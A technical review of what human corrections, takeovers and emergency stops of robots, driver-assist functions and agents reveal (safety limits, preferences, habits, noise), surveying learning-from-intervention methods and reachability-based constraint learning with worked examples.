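# What human corrections reveal: safety limits, preferences, habits and noise

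## A correction and the causes it can have

A correction is any human input that changes what an autonomous system was doing or was about to do. For example, a factory worker might push a robot arm aside, a driver might press the gas pedal while cruise control is running, or an office worker might stop a software agent before it submits a form. The input fixes the immediate problem and also leaves a record, which engineers feed to learning algorithms in the hope that the machine will need less correcting next time.

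Before an algorithm can learn from a correction, its designers must decide what the correction is evidence of. It might reflect the person's goal, a boundary the person wants kept, or just a better action for that moment. Each of these is a latent quantity, meaning that the algorithm can't observe it directly and must infer it from what the person did. If the correction had a different cause from the one the designers assumed, the inference is a misattribution. A robot that treats every correction as an absolute limit will avoid a lot of harmless behaviour. If it mistakes a real limit for a preference, it will cross that limit once the gain is large enough.

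Researchers often include a purpose in their definition of a correction. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), for example, defines correction feedback as a person changing a robot's motion during a task to help it succeed. Many corrections do have that purpose, but a driver who brushes a pedal by accident also changes what the car is doing, and that change appears in the log with the rest. It is therefore safer to start from a broader definition that doesn't require a purpose.

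### Ways of supervising a machine

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance through cameras, a data link and an input device. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025) describes three remote modes, based on interviews with 15 people in the sidewalk delivery robot industry. In monitoring, an operator watches the video and status of several robots. One interviewee said the usual number is three robots per person, or about seven at the most advanced companies. In tele-assistance, the operator gives a high-level command such as "go" or marks a destination on a map, and the robot works out how to move. In tele-driving, the operator steers directly, sometimes with an ordinary game controller, until the robot can continue alone. If all of these fail, the company sends a field team.

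Most of these robots drive themselves most of the time, while a supervisor watches and may correct them. This is called supervised autonomy. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, trace the idea to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan, who described a human setting intermediate goals that a remote robot reaches by itself.

When the supervisor temporarily takes control or stops the system, the correction is called an intervention or a takeover. Control then passes back and forth between person and machine, which engineers call traded control. In shared control, both act on the same controls at once, as when a driver and a lane-keeping motor turn one steering wheel together. Abbink and colleagues add that either could do the task alone under ideal circumstances, and they exclude systems that only warn. The difference matters for learning from corrections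 because traded control gives each correction a clear beginning and end, while learning from shared control requires separating the person's contribution from the machine's.

The emergency stop is the bluntest correction. ISO (2006), the international standards body, defines it as a function, triggered by a single human action, that is meant to avert or reduce hazards to people, damage to machinery or damage to work in progress. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a later edition of the standard, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override other functions. A press of the button doesn't prove that someone was in danger, since the definition also covers a worker who presses it to save a half-finished part.

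### Policy, reward, value and constraint

In machine learning, a state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as where the robot and the people near it are. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its action in each state. A reward is a number that scores how good a state or an action is, and a value function gives the total reward expected from a state onward, or from an action taken in that state onward. An action can have a low immediate reward and still have a high value. For example, a delivery robot that stops to let someone pass loses a few seconds of reward, but the value remains high because the robot will go on to deliver its parcel.

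A constraint is a condition that behaviour must meet regardless of the reward. A designer who wants a robot to keep away from people can subtract points for coming close, but a large enough bonus for speed will outweigh the penalty. If the designer instead makes a minimum distance a constraint, the robot must keep that distance however large the bonus is.

Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, describe methods that infer each of these from people. Behavioural cloning copies the person's actions, which yields a policy but doesn't explain why the person acted. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, and other methods infer constraints that the policy must stay within. An engineer could feed the same correction to any of these methods.

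### What a correction leaves in the data

The record of a correction includes when it began, what the person did, when they handed control back, and the stretches in which nobody corrected anything. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full example. Its 17 drivers, all recruited within Porsche, commuted for a week in cars with a function that controls speed and leaves steering to the driver. After each takeover, the driver spoke the reason into a phone. On one winding road, the function slowed sharply for a bend, and the driver pressed the gas pedal through the bend and then let the function resume. The car logged the speed, position, pedal use and moment of hand-back, but the driver's reason, simply wanting to go faster there, was recorded only in the voice note.

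The researchers asked for voice notes because earlier attempts to infer the reason for a takeover from vehicle data alone had been difficult and ambiguous. Even with the notes, the reasons for 93 of the 3,335 takeovers remained unknown.

The logged start of a correction comes later than the moment when the person first objected, because of their reaction time and, for a remote operator, the connection delay. Timing can still be a clue to what the person wants, which is the premise of *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes. They logged the seconds before the first correction, the share of the planned path the arm had still to travel, and the force the person applied.

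When control returns to the driving function depends partly on how engineers built the controls. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the Porsche function, releasing the gas pedal returns control to the function at once, while braking switches it off until the driver turns it on again. A long stretch of manual driving after a tap on the brake may mean that the driver was still uneasy, or that they had not yet pulled the lever to turn the function back on.

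Many records consist mostly of periods in which nobody intervened. A lack of intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the person approved of what the robot did, though Wang and colleagues note that some researchers count it as an endorsement. In a pilot study with 13 participants, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues found that many people interrupted a household robot only after it had failed beyond recovery, for example once it had swept all the broken glass (represented by plastic) onto the floor. An operator monitoring seven robots may also fail to intervene because they are looking at a different robot.

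### One correction in a corridor

*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot for apartment buildings, built for Toyota Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji. The robot is 65 centimetres wide and travels at 0.4 metres per second. The researchers consider hallways as narrow as 1.6 metres, where the robot leaves less than a metre for anyone coming the other way. If such a robot drifted from its side of the hallway towards a resident walking to her door, a remote operator might see this on the screen, steer the robot to the wall with a joystick, wait until she had passed and give control back. The log would then contain a time, a steering command, two positions and the return of control.

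The operator may have been enforcing a safety limit, a boundary they never want crossed, whatever the gain. Here the boundary is contact between the robot and the resident. The states in which the harm has already happened form the failure set, and the operator has to act well before the robot gets there. This robot moves sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so shifting it by half a metre takes at least two and a half seconds. In that time it can roll another metre forward while the resident keeps walking. The robot can therefore reach a point where contact has not happened yet but no action is guaranteed to prevent it. The states from which a system can no longer be guaranteed to avoid the failure set make up its backward reachable tube.

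An operator acts on her perceived safe set, the states she believes to be safe, rather than computing that tube, and she may be too cautious or too relaxed. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues suggest that when someone stops a robot near an obstacle, the robot can learn from the distance what that person considers safe.

The resident may instead have been in no danger, and the operator may have been expressing a preference, a ranking of acceptable behaviours that can be traded off against other goods. In that case, she thinks it is more courteous for a robot to make room early, and residents might well agree. In a pilot study with ten people, Shiba and colleagues found that participants liked a robot that moved from the middle of the corridor to the side. They found it uncomfortably close when it moved at six metres, and some found it confusing when it moved at ten. A robot this slow is no danger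 to anyone at six metres, so a correction at that range is probably about courtesy.

A third possibility is that the drift did not prompt the correction. The operator may move every robot to the left wall whenever anyone appears on the screen, near or far, because she learned the job that way. This would be a habit, meaning a person's stable way of intervening that does not depend on the danger or value of the situation.

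The last cause is noise, meaning variation in when or how a person corrects that carries no information about what they want. An operator might push the stick further than she meant to because the video stuttered, or take the controls of the wrong robot. Practised users make such mistakes too. In the commuting study, Schwager and colleagues labelled 77 takeovers as unintentional.

A single correction can have several of these causes. The operator may have stepped in to prevent a collision, chosen the left wall out of habit, and stopped at that exact distance from it by chance. An engineer may therefore need to explain the timing, direction and size of the input separately.

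### A stuck robot, and work outside the design

Many corrections fit none of the four causes. Sometimes the machine is stuck but isn't harming or offending anyone. The interviewees in *Navigating the Last Mile* describe stepping in to get a robot moving when its wheels are trapped in a groove in the pavement, parked scooters block the sidewalk, or pranksters set down a traffic cone to see whether it will stop. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports the same motive among eight people familiar with teleoperation who supervised simulated robots on three manipulation tasks. The robots had been making less progress just before takeovers than at other times. Users of web agents also step in when the software repeats the same useless action, according to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). An algorithm that interprets such help as a warning may teach the robot to avoid places where it only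 needed help to keep moving.

In other cases the person does work that the machine was never built to do. Engineers call the conditions a system is meant to handle its operational design domain. The Porsche function follows the car ahead, but its designers left red lights and give-way junctions to the driver, who must brake for them every time. Schwager and colleagues use the term mandatory for such takeovers, as opposed to voluntary ones, in which drivers adjust a system that is working as intended. Mandatory takeovers are common. In the commuting study, interactions with traffic accounted for 27.7 percent of takeovers, with each driver weighted equally. The limit can also be legal. One interviewee from the delivery business described places where regulation forbids a robot to cross a road autonomously, so the operator must take control and drive it across.

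### What would change the correction

Because many causes could produce the same log entry, we can define a correction's cause by what would have had to be different for the correction to change, but not by a description of the event alone. Suppose we replay the corridor scene, changing at most one thing each time. In one version, there is more to gain from crossing the boundary, perhaps because the parcel is late and the company pays for punctuality. In another, the robot is on a different errand, or a different operator is on shift. In the last, nothing changes, and the same operator meets the same scene again.

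| Cause | Higher reward for crossing | Different task | Different supervisor | Same scene again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Correction stays at any price | Stays wherever the same harm threatens | Stays, though the timing may shift | Returns |
| Preference | Shrinks or vanishes at some price | May change with what is at stake | May change with taste | Returns |
| Habit | Stays | Stays | Changes | Returns |
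| Noise | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | Varies or disappears |
| Help for a stuck robot | No effect, since there is no boundary | Vanishes if the robot can now make progress | Stays, sooner or later according to patience | Returns if the robot stalls again |
| Work outside the design | No effect | Vanishes if the design covers the new task | Stays | Returns |

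Varying the reward can help distinguish a safety limit from a preference, but only acceptance is conclusive. If the operator lets the robot squeeze past the resident once the bonus is high enough, her earlier correction was a preference. If she refuses, she may have a limit, or the bonus may have been too small. Nobody can test every bonus, so the claim that something is a limit always goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

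A habit also persists when the reward rises or the task changes, so it looks the same as a limit until a different person operates the robot. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this change of operator in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They showed 27 people identical recordings of a robot exploring tunnels and let each person intervene once per recording. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience. Since everyone saw the same robot behavior, the difference must lie in the people, although it probably had more to do with their patience with a struggling robot than with any fixed routine.

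Changing the supervisor is an imperfect test of habit. Two operators can agree that the robot must never touch a resident but disagree about how near is dangerous, because their perceived safe sets differ. A change in the timing of corrections therefore does not show that the safety limit was unreal. Operators who trained at the same company may also share a habit, and then replacing one with another will not reveal it. The only way to detect a shared habit is to change the danger itself, for example by putting the resident behind a partition where the robot cannot reach her. An operator who still steers the robot to the wall was not responding to a risk of contact.

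Repetition helps rule out noise as the cause of a correction. In their later paper, Schwager and colleagues report a further analysis of the commuting data, in which individual drivers consistently took over in a few particular curves but not in other, similar ones. Chance is unlikely to produce takeovers in the same curve day after day, but repetition cannot show whether they were preferences or habits. Inferring noise from a lack of repetition is less reliable, because a real road never offers quite the same scene twice and a takeover that happens once may have been a sensible response to a cyclist.

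In the same paper, 43 people in a driving simulator used a version of the function that skipped the check and learned from every input on a fixed route, including accidental ones. Drivers found it difficult and irritating to overwrite the accidental inputs it had learned. The researchers concluded that such a system should sort takeovers by reason and collect them over several drives before learning from them.

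If an operator is always half a second late, the definitions count that lag as part of her stable way of intervening, and only the variation around it as noise. Averaging over many corrections removes the variation but leaves the lag. Schwager and colleagues correct for the lag separately, by stretching the driver's recorded speeds backwards along the road by the distance driven in at most three seconds.

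### Hard cases

The corridor operator keeps robots further from residents than any risk of collision requires, for the residents' comfort. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) measured how comfort changes with distance. A humanoid robot drove past 32 people as they walked down a corridor, at distances from 50 to 130 centimetres, and after each pass they rated their comfort on a seven-point scale. The average rating rose from 4.12 at 50 centimetres to 6.65 at 110. Beyond 90 centimetres, each additional 10 centimetres made no significant difference. Comfort changed gradually, with no clear threshold between comfortable and uncomfortable distances. The researchers say that this makes an acceptable distance hard to set, and that developers might accept less comfort where the robot's efficiency matters more. Since comfort can reasonably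 be traded for efficiency in this way, the operator's extra distance is a preference.

A gap that widens as the robot speeds up can reflect comfort rather than danger. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that the distance pedestrians prefer also grows with the robot's speed. Within the comfortable gap is a much narrower one that nobody would trade away. A single swerve can protect both, in which case a learner should treat the narrower gap as a limit and the remaining distance as negotiable.

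In the study by Schwager and colleagues, 15 of the 17 commuters set the function to a speed above the legal limit at least once. For those drivers the legal limit was not a safety limit in the defined sense, because they crossed it in order to drive faster. The other two may have regarded it as inviolable, or may just have been content with the pace. None of this is evidence about whether the car ought to obey the law. A manufacturer can impose the legal limit as a constraint without looking at anyone's takeovers, and has reason to consider doing so, because the function that learned in the simulator could afterwards drive faster than the legal speed on its display.

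Experts sometimes take over and cannot say why. These corrections aren't necessarily noise, because the categories are defined by what would change a correction, not by whether the expert can explain it. If the operator is uneasy again when she watches the same recording a month later, the correction was not noise. If colleagues with different training step in near the same place, and none of them would let the robot continue for any bonus, the correction behaves like a safety limit, even though nobody can yet say where the limit is.

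Unease of this kind can have a real cause that the sensors miss. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news article republished by a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that a Coco Robotics robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026. Its sensors could hardly detect the glass in the dull light. But a remote operator had decided to take the robot through the shelter, so the crash is also a reason to be wary of deferring to operators, whose corrections can be confident but wrong.

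After the crash Coco told its operators that robots should never travel through bus shelters, however good the visibility seems. This categorical rule served a safety limit when the company issued it. Some years later, the same operators might have robots that detect glass reliably (a doctoral student at the laboratory is already working on an ultrasonic sensor for this) and still steer around every shelter. Neither a bonus nor a different errand would change their behaviour, and a colleague trained on the same rule would do the same. Their corrections would match a safety limit in every column of the table. Only a change in the danger can distinguish a safety limit from a habit here. If the operators also steer around an open frame from which someone has removed the glass, the rule has become a habit. The takeovers that regulators require at road crossings could also become habits. If an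 authority lifted the requirement and operators kept taking the joystick at every kerb, the log would look the same as before, although the cause had changed.

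## What learning algorithms assume a correction reveals

Designers usually build their assumption about the cause of a correction into a loss, a score of the algorithm's errors that training minimizes. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* divides most earlier work into methods that treat a correction as a demonstration of what to do and methods that treat it as a preference for the new motion over the old. Neither kind uses information about when the person stepped in or the long stretches in which nobody did. Other researchers have built losses that use this information.

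### Copying the corrective action

The simplest assumption is that the robot should have done what the person did. It comes from attempts to fix behavioural cloning. A policy that copies recorded driving makes small errors that carry the car to places where the human never drove, and there it makes larger errors. An algorithm from 2011 called DAgger lets the partly trained policy drive and collects an expert's actions in the states it reaches. In one common arrangement, a weighted coin toss at every time step decides whether the expert or the policy controls the car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) objects that people steer poorly this way because the car seems to respond late. In its human-gated version, the expert decides when to take over and when to hand back control.

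The expert is supposed to step in when the car leaves the permitted set, which contains the states that are safe "as judged by the human expert". A gate g(x) equals 1 if state x is outside this set and 0 if it is inside. The action that the car carries out is then

g(x) × expert's action + (1 − g(x)) × policy's action.

The training data starts as a set of ordinary demonstrations, and the algorithm adds only the moments with g(x) = 1, when the expert has taken over. The policy then learns to copy all of this data. The algorithm treats everything the expert did during a takeover as correct and discards whatever the policy did while the expert watched.

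Kelly and colleagues also use the takeovers to estimate when the policy is safe. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the spread of their answers gives a number the researchers call doubt. They record the doubt at each takeover and average the last quarter of these records to get a threshold, below which they estimate that the policy is safe. To test the threshold, they started a simulated car from similar positions with doubt above and below it. From the low-doubt positions, the car had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre and a twentieth as many departures from the road. So in this task, which involved weaving between stationary cars, the expert's takeovers did carry information about danger. In a footnote, the researchers rule out the method where an expert can't quickly recognise and react to unsafe situations. That could easily include a remote operator whose video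 link stutters.

Later work changed how much each takeover counts. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) weights the data by whether a person was in control, on the assumption that people take over when a robot struggles to enter a bottleneck in the task and let go once it is through. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *UniIntervene++* that Sirius treats takeovers both as actions to copy and as evidence of how much people trust the robot. Their own system still stores human takeovers among the demonstrations, but the robot learns from a reward for completing the task, so it can learn to take a different action from the one the human chose.

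### Inferring a reward from a push

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a push on a robot arm is evidence of a reward. In its example, an arm carries a coffee mug high above a table, and someone who thinks the mug would break if dropped pushes the arm down. Ordinary controllers yield to the push and then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the arm to infer that lower is better and carry the mug low for the rest of the task.

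They describe each moment by a list of features φ, such as the height of the mug, and give the reward as

θ · φ − λ‖u‖².

Here θ is a list of weights for how much each feature matters, u is the torque the person applies, and λ sets how heavily that effort is penalized. Only the person knows θ. The researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of a push is proportional to e raised to the value of the resulting motion. People are therefore more likely to make good pushes than bad ones, but they sometimes make bad ones.

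Calculating these values for every possible θ would take too long while the arm is moving. The robot instead bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as the one the person wants. If F stands for the features added up along a path, the update is

new θ = old θ + α × [F(bent path) − F(planned path)],

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the heights along the planned path add up to 12, those along the bent path add up to 9, and α is 0.1. The weight on height falls by 0.3, and the robot plans a lower path. The effort term influences which pushes are likely but drops out of the update, because it doesn't depend on θ. If nobody touches the arm, the two paths are identical and the weights stay as they were.

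In one study, ten people corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They needed less force and less time when the arm learned from their corrections. However, the researchers had chosen the objective for each task and shown it to the participants beforehand. The result supports the arm's learning update when people push towards a known goal, but the study doesn't show how often people push for that reason outside the laboratory.

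*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account, explicitly assumes that the path bent by a person's push has a higher reward than the planned one. It also considers the alternative that pushes are random disturbances. In that case, the likelihood of a push would not depend on what the person valued, and the robot should learn nothing from it.

Real pushes often mix intended and accidental changes. Someone who pushes a mug down may tilt it by accident, and the update above would then also reduce the weight on keeping it upright. Losey and colleagues deal with this by changing only one weight at each time step, the one for the feature that best matches the push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the approach to series of connected pushes. Bobu and colleagues extend it to address another problem,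 which is that designers choose the features in advance. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, their robot gives less weight to a correction that its current model explains badly.

None of these refinements lets the robot learn a safety limit, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in one feature can make up for a loss in any other.

### Treating silence as approval

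Both approaches ignore the periods without corrections. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues used them in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). They assume that the person considers some combinations of state and action good enough. While the robot stays within these, the person leaves it alone, even if she would have acted differently herself. As soon as it leaves them, she takes over and brings it back.

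The robot learns a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s, with a threshold B between good enough and not. Each part of the log puts a different constraint on this cost:

- While the person is silent, C(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last steps before a takeover, C(s, a) > B.
- During the takeover, the person's action costs less than any alternative.

The loss grows as the robot's estimates violate these constraints by more. A silent moment adds max(0, C − B), a moment just before a takeover adds max(0, B − C), and a moment during a takeover adds max(0, C(s, a) − C(s, a′)) for each alternative a′ to the person's action a. B is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to zero.

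Designers must still decide how many steps before a takeover to count as bad. Spencer and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale car that planned 15 steps ahead, about three metres, and marked the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. They chose this number to match the car's planning rather than the driver's reaction time, which they considered much shorter. That choice would be harder to defend for a slower robot with a distracted supervisor.

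They point out that HG-DAgger uses only the constraint on actions during takeovers. They argue that a policy trained this way can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. In simulation, the new method learned from fewer samples than HG-DAgger. On the real car, HG-DAgger needed fewer samples of expert driving to stop colliding at a right turn, 223 compared with 311 for the new method. But the car trained with HG-DAgger weaved, and its steering was about 60 percent jerkier, probably because most of its data came from abrupt recoveries.

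For the tests on the real car, the researchers asked their expert to intervene as consistently as possible to avoid collisions and prevent jerky steering. Avoiding a collision is plausibly a safety limit, whereas smooth steering is something most people would trade for other things. With a single threshold B, the robot learns that both collisions and jerky steering are on the wrong side of the threshold, and the loss does not distinguish harm from annoyance. The same would happen in the corridor if the operator stepped in at six metres out of courtesy and at one metre to prevent a collision.

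Spencer and colleagues limit their claims to consistent experts. When they varied a simulated expert's threshold for intervening, learning slowed both when the expert corrected minor lapses and when it hardly intervened.

### Weighing the gain against the effort

People also stay silent because intervening is a nuisance, or because they expect the robot to correct itself. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes both reasons in its model of when people intervene. It compares a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar with one moving towards a plastic jar. People are more likely to stop the robot approaching the glass jar, because a collision would be worse, but only if they expect it to hit the jar.

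Suppose the person would take action a in state s. Korkmaz and Bıyık put the probability that she steps in at

Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c ).

Q is the value of an action, a′ is the action she expects from the robot, and E is the average over her expectations, because she decides before she sees what the robot does. The number c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes 84 percent and −1 becomes 16 percent. The person also chooses a noisily, with probability proportional to e raised to Q(s, a).

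For the corridor operator, let c be 3, the figure Korkmaz and Bıyık used for a simulated moon lander; the other numbers are invented. Steering to the wall has a value of 5 and continuing straight has a value of 1. The operator thinks the robot has a 90 percent chance of continuing straight and a 10 percent chance of making room by itself, so she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from it. Her own action is better by 3.6, which leaves 0.6 after subtracting c for the effort, and Φ(0.6) is about 0.73. The probability that she would choose the wall is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹), or 0.98. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 71 percent chance that she steps in, and the cases in which she would have gone straight herself add almost nothing.

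The table below changes one number at a time.

| Situation | Value of going straight | Expected chance that the robot goes straight | Effort c | Chance that she steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 90% | 3 | 71% |
| She expects the robot to make room | 1 | 10% | 3 | 0.5% |
| The controls are awkward | 1 | 90% | 5 | 8% |
| Going straight costs less | 4 | 90% | 3 | 1% |

When she trusts the robot, the operator almost never steps in, although going straight would be just as bad as before. Her silence then reflects her expectations and is weak evidence about the danger. In the bottom row, going straight could be less bad either because the resident is behind a partition or because the company has added a bonus for punctuality. The model predicts the same behaviour in both cases, but an operator with a safety limit would step in less often only if there were a partition. Unless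 the penalty for contact were infinite, a large enough bonus would outweigh it.

The robot doesn't know Q, but Korkmaz and Bıyık can replace it with the policy they are training. This works because, if people choose actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to Q, the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Half of the loss measures how well the model predicts whether the person stepped in at each moment, and the other half measures how well it predicts what the person did after taking over. Training adjusts the policy together with a second network that represents what the person expects of the robot.

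The simulations can't show how well the model describes people, because the simulated humans stepped in according to the same formula. In a study where ten people supervised a robot arm fitting a block through a hole, the model predicted interventions better than a plain neural network did, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. This is some evidence for the model, though both baselines were weak. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* objects that the work doesn't evaluate whether the model reflects how people actually decide. Nobody measured the effort c either. Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned it to keep simulated interventions below 30 percent, and it ranged from 3 to 150 between tasks, partly because the policies' log-probabilities differed in scale.

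*RLIF* (2023), which turns takeovers into negative rewards, also uses thresholds on value. Some of its simulated experts step in when their own action is sufficiently better than the robot's. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) allows a more general rule, in which each state-action pair has its own probability of triggering an emergency stop.

### Ranking motions and moments

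A correction may be better than what the robot was doing without being good. The operator who jerks the joystick to save a resident's foot doesn't mean that robots should drive like that. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, therefore use corrections only to rank behaviours. They rank the corrected motion above the rest of the robot's planned motion, either as a whole or step by step.

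They also rank the moments before the correction. One version ranks every moment above the one that follows it, assuming that the robot's behaviour looked worse and worse until the person stepped in. Another assumes that the behaviour improved up to some peak and then deteriorated, so later moments rank higher before the peak and lower after it. The log doesn't show where the peak was, so the algorithm has to estimate it during training.

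If V is the value that the robot assigns to a behaviour, the probability that the person prefers a to b is

Φ( [V(a) − V(b)] / σ ),

where σ is the amount of noise in the rankings. Training looks for the V that makes the observed rankings most probable. With σ at 0.1, the setting in the paper, a difference of 0.1 in value corresponds to a preference with 84 percent probability.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. Step-by-step comparisons of the corrected and planned motions identified the task's goal well. Rankings that assume value falls steadily best predicted when a correction would come. In the runs the researchers used to choose their settings, these predictions were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for the step-by-step comparisons. Allowing for a peak in value did not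 improve on assuming a steady fall. A combination of the two best rankings beat a version of MILE on both tasks, though the researchers had adapted MILE to learn values instead of a policy.

The forecasts got worse for five of the six models when the researchers shuffled the order of the values, so the run-up to a correction seems to contain information. But it doesn't identify the cause, because value can fall when the arm is approaching something fragile, heading for the wrong place or wasting time. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

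### Four premises

Most of these methods depend on at least one of four premises about the supervisor:

- People step in only when the robot crosses some threshold.
- They judge correctly whether it has crossed it.
- Their correction is better than the behaviour it replaces.
- Their silence means that they accept what the robot is doing.

| Method | Threshold | Correct judgement | Better correction | Silence as acceptance |
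|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Only for the doubt threshold | Only for the doubt threshold | Yes, and the action must be right | No |
| Bajcsy and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Spencer and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if the boundary is to mean safety | Yes, except when learning from stops alone | Yes, until shortly before a takeover |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | Yes, with some noise | Yes, including what the robot will do next | Usually | Only that stepping in was not worth the effort |
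| Wang and Fitzgerald | No | No | Yes, but it need not be good | No |

All five methods normally need the correction to be an improvement, but the effect of one that isn't would differ between them. A driver who brushes the gas pedal by accident gives HG-DAgger a wrong action to copy. Wang and Fitzgerald's method would receive a false ranking, which does less damage if most of the other rankings are true.

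Some data on real takeovers don't fit the threshold premise. In the data behind *Q-OIL*, the value of the robot's next action, relative to the best available one, was nearly the same when people stepped in as when they didn't. A threshold on the present action therefore can't explain the takeovers, although a threshold on the lack of progress beforehand might. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state and doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot will fail.

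Silence is risky evidence for a similar reason. If Spencer and colleagues' method learned from people who step in only after a failure, as many did in Hedlund-Botti and colleagues' pilot study, it would label all but the last few steps as good enough, including the steps that made the failure unavoidable. HG-DAgger and the method for learning from pushes avoid this mistake by discarding the silent periods, but this means they ignore most of what the supervisor saw.

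A robot that only has to satisfy one operator can learn her threshold for taking over even if she is mistaken about the danger, as long as she is consistent. But some researchers use takeovers to estimate a safe set, the states in which a robot can actually avoid harm. These researchers need the operator to be right about the robot's brakes, its speed and the people around it, or at least to be wrong in a way the researchers can model.

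## Safety limits and how far corrections can reveal them

When an operator stops a robot in front of a wall, her correction is most directly evidence of her perceived safe set. But an engineer setting a safety limit usually needs to know the failure set (here, contact with the wall) or the larger backward reachable tube around it.

### One wall and two sets of brakes

A robot moving at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. At 2 metres per second, it needs 1 metre if it brakes at 2 m/s² and 2 metres if it brakes at 1 m/s². A robot 1.5 metres from the wall is therefore safe with the stronger brakes and certain to crash with the weaker ones, so the safety limit depends on the robot as well as on where the wall is.

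If d is the distance to the wall, then

V = d − v² / 2a

is the gap that would remain if the robot braked as hard as it could from now on. The robot is in the tube when V is below zero. Robots that steer, or that wind can push around, rarely allow such a simple formula. For these, engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game. The robot tries to stay away from the failure set, a disturbance such as the wind tries to push it in, and V is the closest the robot gets when both play perfectly.

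An operator has to judge V by eye. If she stops the robot with the stronger brakes 2 metres from the wall, she may wrongly believe that its brakes are weak, or she may know the brakes and want a spare metre. One stop can't show which explanation is right, but stops at different speeds can. If the robot approaches at 4 metres per second, an operator who underrates the brakes will stop it 8 metres away, and one who wants a spare metre will stop it at 5.

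### What safe demonstrations reveal

The clearest mathematical result on this question concerns demonstrations, in which an expert drives the whole way. Inverse constraint learning starts from safe demonstrations and a known reward, and infers what the expert was avoiding. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone driving through a forest. If the reward favours short routes and the driver keeps making detours, something must be blocking the direct route. The learned constraint should forbid high-reward behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't.

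Qadri and colleagues use an algorithm that Kim and colleagues published in 2023. It repeats two steps:

- Train a policy that collects as much reward as possible while obeying the current constraint.
- Choose a new constraint that penalizes the states this policy visits as heavily as possible, relative to the states the expert visits.

In the multi-task form, the expert demonstrates many tasks with different starting points and goals but the same obstacles, and the second step averages over all of them. A driver who makes only one trip leaves most of the forest unvisited, and the algorithm might forbid places that were merely out of the way.

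Qadri and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions this procedure produces the backward reachable tube around the trees, not a map of the trees themselves. Their Lemma 4.1 shows that an expert who tries to avoid only the failure set (the trees) has the same best policies as one who tries to avoid the whole tube, if both maximize the same reward. Anyone who enters the tube will go on to hit a tree, so an expert who never hits trees never enters the tube. The tube also contains the trees, so an expert who avoids the tube avoids them too. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which of the two sets the expert was trying to avoid.

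The argument assumes the worst possible disturbances. In calm weather a driver might enter the tube and come out safely, and her demonstrations would then make the tube look smaller than it is.

Theorem 4.2 adds that a single ideal round of learning recovers the tube exactly. It assumes that both the expert and the learner get a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that each visits every state open to it at least occasionally. The learner begins without any constraint and goes everywhere. The algorithm then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. For each state s, the best possible classifier gives the score

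log( learner's share of time in s / expert's share of time in s ).

If the learner spends 2 percent of its time in a state and the expert spends 1 percent, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. The score is infinite inside the tube, where the expert spends no time, and finite everywhere else, so the states with infinite scores are exactly those in the tube.

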